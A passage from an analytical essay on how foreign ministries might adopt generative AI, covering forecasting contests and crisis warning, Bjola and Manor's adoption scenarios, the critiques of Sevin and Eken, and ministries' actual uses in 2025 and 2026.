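The rarity of crises is a separate obstacle from secrecy. A model that learns only by counting past cases can do little with a rare event. An LLM can also draw on comparable events and the latest news, as a human analyst does, so the shortage of identical cases matters less than it did. But comparisons can mislead, and some scholars of digital diplomacy worry that AI will prepare ministries for past crises rather than new ones.

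Secrecy is the stronger objection, because a tool that relies on news reports cannot detect a plan that leaves no trace in them. But this objection does not show that human analysts would do better. Israel's intelligence services had far more information than the news provides, and they still did not stop the attack. Both human analysts and AI tools might be able to warn that the risk has risen, but not give the date.

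### What forecasting contests measure

AI forecasting has improved greatly since Ambühl spoke. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems, or bots, estimate the probability of future events. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers entered a contest with 348 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 96 of them. The professionals still did much better than the bots.

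A different test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the two were roughly level in 2026. This is evidence against the assumption that human experts generally forecast better than AI.

Even the best bot in a forecasting contest is not a crisis-warning system. According to Metaculus, contest questions in spring 2026 included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Someone had already identified the event, set the deadline and defined what would count as a yes. In a foreign ministry, much of the work is noticing which country to ask about.

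A crisis desk also has to revise its view whenever troops move or a government falls, whereas Metaculus (2026) does not require bots in its normal FutureEval contests to update their forecasts. Governments planning an attack have strong reasons to hide their intentions, while few people have reason to conceal Tesla's deliveries from a forecaster.

Even when a bot matches superforecasters in a contest, its score also doesn't show how many crises it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise among nearly 200 mostly calm countries, which is what a ministry most needs to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that contest scores only rank forecasters against one another, because a success rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were.

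A ministry could test a model against its own desk officers. Every Monday, it could ask both for the probability of a defined crisis in each country that week and record their answers before anyone knew the outcome. That would provide the comparison with experts that Bjola called for in 2022, on the events the ministry cares about.

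## How far foreign ministries should go in adopting generative AI

Once a ministry has found a tool it trusts, it still has to decide how many departments should use the tool and how much of their work the tool should take over. In their 2024 article on generative AI, Bjola and Ilan Manor treat these as separate questions and have a term for each.

### Horizontal and vertical acceleration

Horizontal acceleration is the spread of a new digital technology to more areas of diplomacy, as when consular staff start using ChatGPT and the press office and trade negotiators follow. Vertical acceleration is the deepening of its effects within diplomacy, as when the press office first uses ChatGPT to correct grammar and later lets it choose the message. The term "acceleration" reflects an interest in how AI affects time and distance in diplomatic work.

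Bjola and Manor describe three possible outcomes, named after figures from Greek myth. In the Dedalus scenario, AI affects only a few areas and mostly changes diplomats' daily routines. In the Heracles scenario, AI systems deal with one another and human diplomats become mere messengers, which they call "the end of diplomacy". The Pygmalion scenario covers the range between these two, and they expect many ministries to settle there. Rauhut Kompaniets describes the full range as running from AI as an assistant to AI taking over core functions.

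The middle is very large because a ministry can get there in opposite ways. It can use AI in every department for a limited purpose, such as summarising emails, or it can fully automate a task in a single area, such as letting software renew passports without an officer. Bjola had already discussed passport renewals in a January 2020 working paper for the Emirates Diplomatic Academy, where he used "emancipation" for AI that completes a task by itself and "equipping" for AI that only reduces the mental effort.

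The two ministries also face different risks, so knowing that both are "Pygmalion" ministries would help neither of them. Hundreds of people at the ministry with the email summaries might paste in something confidential, while the other ministry's passport software may turn down a valid application without any officer noticing.

### One negotiation in three scenarios

Suppose two neighbouring countries are about to negotiate fishing rights. Only the outlines of the scenarios come from Bjola and Manor.

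Under Dedalus, an official asks an LLM to summarise the last three fisheries agreements and list what the neighbouring country's ministers have said about cod quotas. This saves her a few days, even after she checks the result. Her team still works out for itself what to ask for.

Under Pygmalion, the team also asks the model to play the neighbour and respond to different proposals. The model suggests trading some of the cod quota for access to a port, which nobody on the team had considered. The chief negotiator asks the embassy whether the neighbour would ever open that port, and then decides whether to make the offer.

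In 2020, Bjola wrote that simulations could serve negotiations with ambitious goals and small budgets. He rated AI's overall potential as strong in international negotiations and consular services, and as medium in crisis management and public diplomacy. These ratings measured how smoothly a ministry could adopt AI in each area, so a strong rating does not mean that mistakes would be harmless.

The call to the embassy is important. In a scenario published by the Carnegie Council (2024), an American ethics institute, diplomats use tactics that an LLM recommended and the negotiations fail. The scenario gives three causes: people's tendency to trust a computer's output over human judgement, disorganised use of LLMs among staff, and a poor understanding of why models hallucinate. A negotiator who offered up the cod without calling the embassy would be an example of the first.

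Under Heracles, each country gives its own AI system a list of goals and limits. The systems exchange offers overnight, and in the morning the diplomats take the agreed text to their ministers. If a minister asks why the country gave up so much cod, the diplomat may only be able to answer that the machine said so, which Bjola told MPs was unacceptable.

Ministries could drift into this, though it is hard to imagine one choosing it. If each round of the fisheries talks takes three days of drafting and one day of review, ten rounds take 40 days. If AI cuts the drafting to an hour, ten rounds take a little over ten days, nearly all of it review. The only way to go much faster is to review less. A ministry that would rather keep the full day of review may still cut it if the other side answers within the hour.

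In his 2020 paper, Bjola expected AI to automate routine tasks at the lower levels but probably stay out of strategic decisions, for technical and ethical reasons. The technical reasons have weakened a good deal since then, but the ethical ones have not, because they concern who should answer for a decision, and a better model does not change that. Yet in the same paper he also described a system that would constantly adapt its recommendations as events changed, which he considered a potentially revolutionary contribution.

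### The case for starting with diplomacy's problems

Sevin and Eken (2024), in *Yet another turn?*, object to the habit of asking how diplomacy will adapt to AI. They argue that scholars of international relations have announced one "turn" after another, each time expecting a new actor, idea or technology to transform the field, and have usually been disappointed. One of their examples is Second Life, a virtual world launched in 2003, where Sweden and a few other countries opened embassies. None was still open when Sevin and Eken wrote, and the embassies and land that governments later acquired in the metaverse, a newer version of the same idea, were also unused.

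The comparison with Second Life is useful as a warning about enthusiasm, but not as a forecast of how generative AI will fare. Sevin and Eken expect generative AI to change people's lives far more than Second Life did. Diplomats also had to persuade foreigners to visit a virtual embassy, whereas an LLM that translates a cable is useful even if nobody outside the ministry knows about it.

Their argument about trust is better. They regard diplomacy as an art of human relations, in which people build trust slowly, through emotional and physical cues and with their countries' histories in mind. They cite Jordan and Israel, where trust-building in the 1990s helped move the two countries from conflict to cooperation over water. They contrast this with AI research on the board game Diplomacy, in which players form alliances and can betray their allies. An algorithm in the game could trust a player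 simply because that player had kept earlier promises.

A record of kept promises matters in real diplomacy too, and an LLM could compile one quickly. But a fisheries negotiator also wants to know whether her counterpart can get the deal through his parliament, and he may tell her privately only if he trusts her not to repeat it. She can rely on his promise partly because breaking it would hurt his reputation. An AI system has no career to lose, so any trust in it would have to rest on the government behind it.

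Sevin and Eken also reply to an idea similar to the Heracles scenario. In a 2017 talk, the French diplomat David Cvach praised "cold and analytical" diplomats and imagined a shared platform, run by a powerful algorithm, that would give weak and strong countries equal opportunities. Sevin and Eken doubt that it would be neutral, because AI systems pick up the prejudices in their data and states depend on commercial platforms whose owners have their own interests. Two ministries that negotiated through the same company's model would both have to trust that company.

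They want researchers and ministries to identify what is going wrong in diplomacy before asking whether AI would help. If fisheries talks have stalled because each side thinks the other is lying about its catch, better drafts won't restart them, but joint inspections of the boats might.

This exposes a limit of Bjola and Manor's two scales, which measure how much AI changes diplomacy, not whether it improves it. A ministry can use them to see where it stands and which way it is moving, but it could move a long way on both while negotiating worse agreements. To decide whether to move at all, it needs something like the added-value test Bjola gave the MPs, which is to identify what AI would do better than the present arrangement. Bjola and his critics are closer on this point than the title "the end of diplomacy" suggests.

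#### Lessons from earlier technologies

Other scholars of digital diplomacy have tried to predict what ministries will do with AI from what they did with social media, virtual worlds and Zoom. They find that adoption has depended not only on a technology's usefulness but also on how the press described it, the policy of the government as a whole, and how much embarrassment a ministry was willing to risk. Ministries with the same needs may therefore differ widely in how quickly and how much they adopt AI.

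These scholars have proposed three scenarios of their own. In the bleakest, diplomats spend their time collecting data for AI systems that make policy recommendations. In another, AI helps diplomats search their ministry's records and follow several crises at once, but they still settle disputes themselves. In the third, diplomats in different countries meet in virtual reality while AI takes notes and translates.

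The bleak version is useful to consider alongside Heracles. Messengers deliver what the machine produces and data gatherers supply what it needs, and both have stopped exercising the judgement they once did. A ministry that watched only for AI systems negotiating with one another could miss the other way human judgement can be lost.

The scholars also warn that ministries may adopt AI to become more certain and end up less so, because biased data leads to decisions with unexpected results. A system trained on a ministry's own files would still be biased, because it would reproduce the biases of the diplomats who wrote them. If an embassy had reported for twenty years that a neighbour was unreliable, a model trained on those reports would repeat that judgment.

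Experience with Zoom gives some support to Sevin and Eken's view. Diplomats relied on it during the pandemic but missed being able to read faces and body language, and it never fully replaced meeting in person. They took more readily to WhatsApp, which let them continue conversations they had begun face to face. If AI follows the same pattern, diplomats will keep using the tools that leave them more time with other people.

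### Bjola's advice on adoption

Bjola's practical advice is scattered across the hearing, the Harvard seminar and the 2020 paper. He stated some of it outright. The rest only follows from what he said, so a ministry should not quote it as his.

Bjola is clearest about where AI fits most easily. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that a mistake in consular work can be fixed, and in 2020 he expected ministries to find the areas where AI works best and use them as testing grounds for further change. He did not say what result should allow a ministry to move on, so a ministry should record the errors in its consular system before extending AI to public diplomacy. Otherwise, it will have learned only that staff got used to the software.

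Bjola also said that people must remain responsible. In the 2020 paper he wrote that AI can work in a crisis only if humans keep control of the process. A ministry that follows his argument would give a named official the power to reject a recommendation and enough time to read it, though Bjola did not state such a rule.

Bjola warned the MPs to be careful about what officials put into ChatGPT, and the Belfer Center lists privacy and security among the challenges he raised at Harvard. He does not recommend a remedy, such as a particular kind of contract or a ministry-owned model, in either source.

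More of the Harvard seminar was about preparing the organisation. Bjola compared how ministries design AI, including their use of architects to design applications, and how they manage the pace of bureaucratic change. His 2020 paper offers a planning sequence called TIID, for task improvement, innovation, integration and deployment. A ministry first decides which task to improve and then how AI could improve it. It then works out what physical and digital resources it needs and which part of the institution will run the system. The fisheries team would start with the days lost searching old agreements, and would decide to buy ChatGPT licences much later, if at all.

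The paper also discusses what Bjola calls exit points, the reasons a ministry might limit, postpone or abandon AI. They include doubts about whether the technology will last, liability for its mistakes, human control, geopolitical consequences and surveillance. Cost is another reason to stop. In an older text on the website of the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, Bjola wrote that the future of AI in diplomacy depends on whether it consistently provides reliable help that justifies the expense. Bjola does not suggest it, but it would be sensible for a ministry to agree on the grounds for stopping before the system goes live, because reversing the decision will be expensive once it has reassigned its passport officers.

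Bjola gives the least advice about gaps between ministries. Besides the power gap he described at Harvard, he noted in 2020 that governments without a strong domestic culture of science and technology would have to attract foreign experts, who were already scarce. AI could help a delegation of three follow more meetings than its members can attend. But a delegation of thirty can use the same tools and has more money and staff to check the results, so AI may improve the work of both without narrowing the gap. Poorer ministries could share a system and its costs, but they would first have to agree on who may see the data.

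Bjola also told the MPs that regulation involves deciding what to regulate and how precisely, finding the right partners, and making the rules work in practice. He favoured cooperation among like-minded countries, for example through the G7, but thought nobody had a clear answer on implementation, since voluntary climate agreements had produced less than people expected. He emphasised data agreements, which govern how countries collect, store and transfer data. Britain's agreements with Canada and others require its partners to respect British data rules, which spreads those rules abroad and helps prepare for AI. He had recently seen no such engagement with African countries by the EU, the United States or Britain, and he agreed when Liam Byrne, the chair, warned of "data colonialism".

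### What ministries were doing in 2025 and 2026

As Britain's Foreign Secretary, David Lammy said that AI will "transform how diplomacy is conducted", according to *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. His former department, the FCDO, describes more modest uses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Besides the translation, document classification and data analysis already mentioned, the department reported that it was taking part in a government-wide pilot of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The FCDO.ai programme coordinates adoption, and an acceptable use policy covers all of these uses.

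This is close to Dedalus. The tasks are routine and existed long before AI, although they already serve both policy and consular teams. An office assistant such as Copilot would spread AI use further horizontally across the ministry, because almost everyone writes emails and reads documents, but it would not necessarily change who makes decisions.

Other ministries seem to have started with similar work. A post from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy describes ministries looking to automate routine tasks such as writing press releases and speeches, and says some have found that AI texts are formulaic and follow a few templates. That is a good reason to keep a human editor, and it limits how far the press office can go vertically before its readers notice.

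Claude Bruderlein of Harvard presented his team's survey of diplomats at a panel in April 2026. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI in Diplomacy* (2026) reports that the survey found adoption of AI growing every year and that Bruderlein expects a large majority of diplomats to be using it by 2027, but it gives no percentages. Such a survey mostly measures horizontal acceleration, because a diplomat who uses AI to translate one letter a month and one who lets a model plan her negotiations may both count as users.

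Bruderlein also argued that properly trained diplomats who use AI will inevitably outperform those who don't. Ministries that believe this prediction will feel pressure to keep up, which could shorten the fisheries team's day of review. He wanted diplomats to aim for better work and resist the temptation to produce more with less effort. Karin Voodla, an Estonian diplomat on the same panel, said that automating repetitive tasks freed time for the human skills diplomacy needs. Sevin and Eken fear that ministries will instead use the savings to cut staff. Both can happen, and the finance ministry may have more influence over the outcome than the diplomats.

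The Belfer Center's report on the US State Department sets out the most ambitious vision. It says AI can already triage emails and simulate negotiations, and warns that any foreign service that lags behind will lose influence. It urges the department to build a secure AI system for all its staff, though it expects AI to remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term. Simulating negotiations counts as Pygmalion if officials use the results to choose what to offer, as the fisheries team did, and as an expensive version of Dedalus if they ignore the results.

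A list of uses doesn't show which of these is happening, because a translated speech may be one of ten things an analyst reads or the only basis for her briefing. A ministry could find out by asking each team what it would do if the tool stopped working for a week. The tool has changed little if the team would only be slower, but a great deal if the team could no longer do its job, whatever its policy on human control.

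AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a new request for each one, may push ministries further down the vertical scale. Pérez-Hernández's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* says most diplomats still use AI passively. They paste in a draft resolution, ask for a summary and close the tab. The same technology could follow six committees at once and track which delegations changed their language in the previous day's debate. Diplomats would no longer have to remember to ask, but the system would also select what to bring to their attention.

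Singapore has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and announced plans to deploy AI agents across its public sector, according to Business Standard (2026). The article warns that junior diplomats still need to develop their own judgement by learning languages, getting to know other cultures and working with senior colleagues. Many of them now learn by writing summaries and first drafts. A ministry that hands all of that work to AI will save time this year, but in fifteen years it will need a chief negotiator who can recognise a bad offer.
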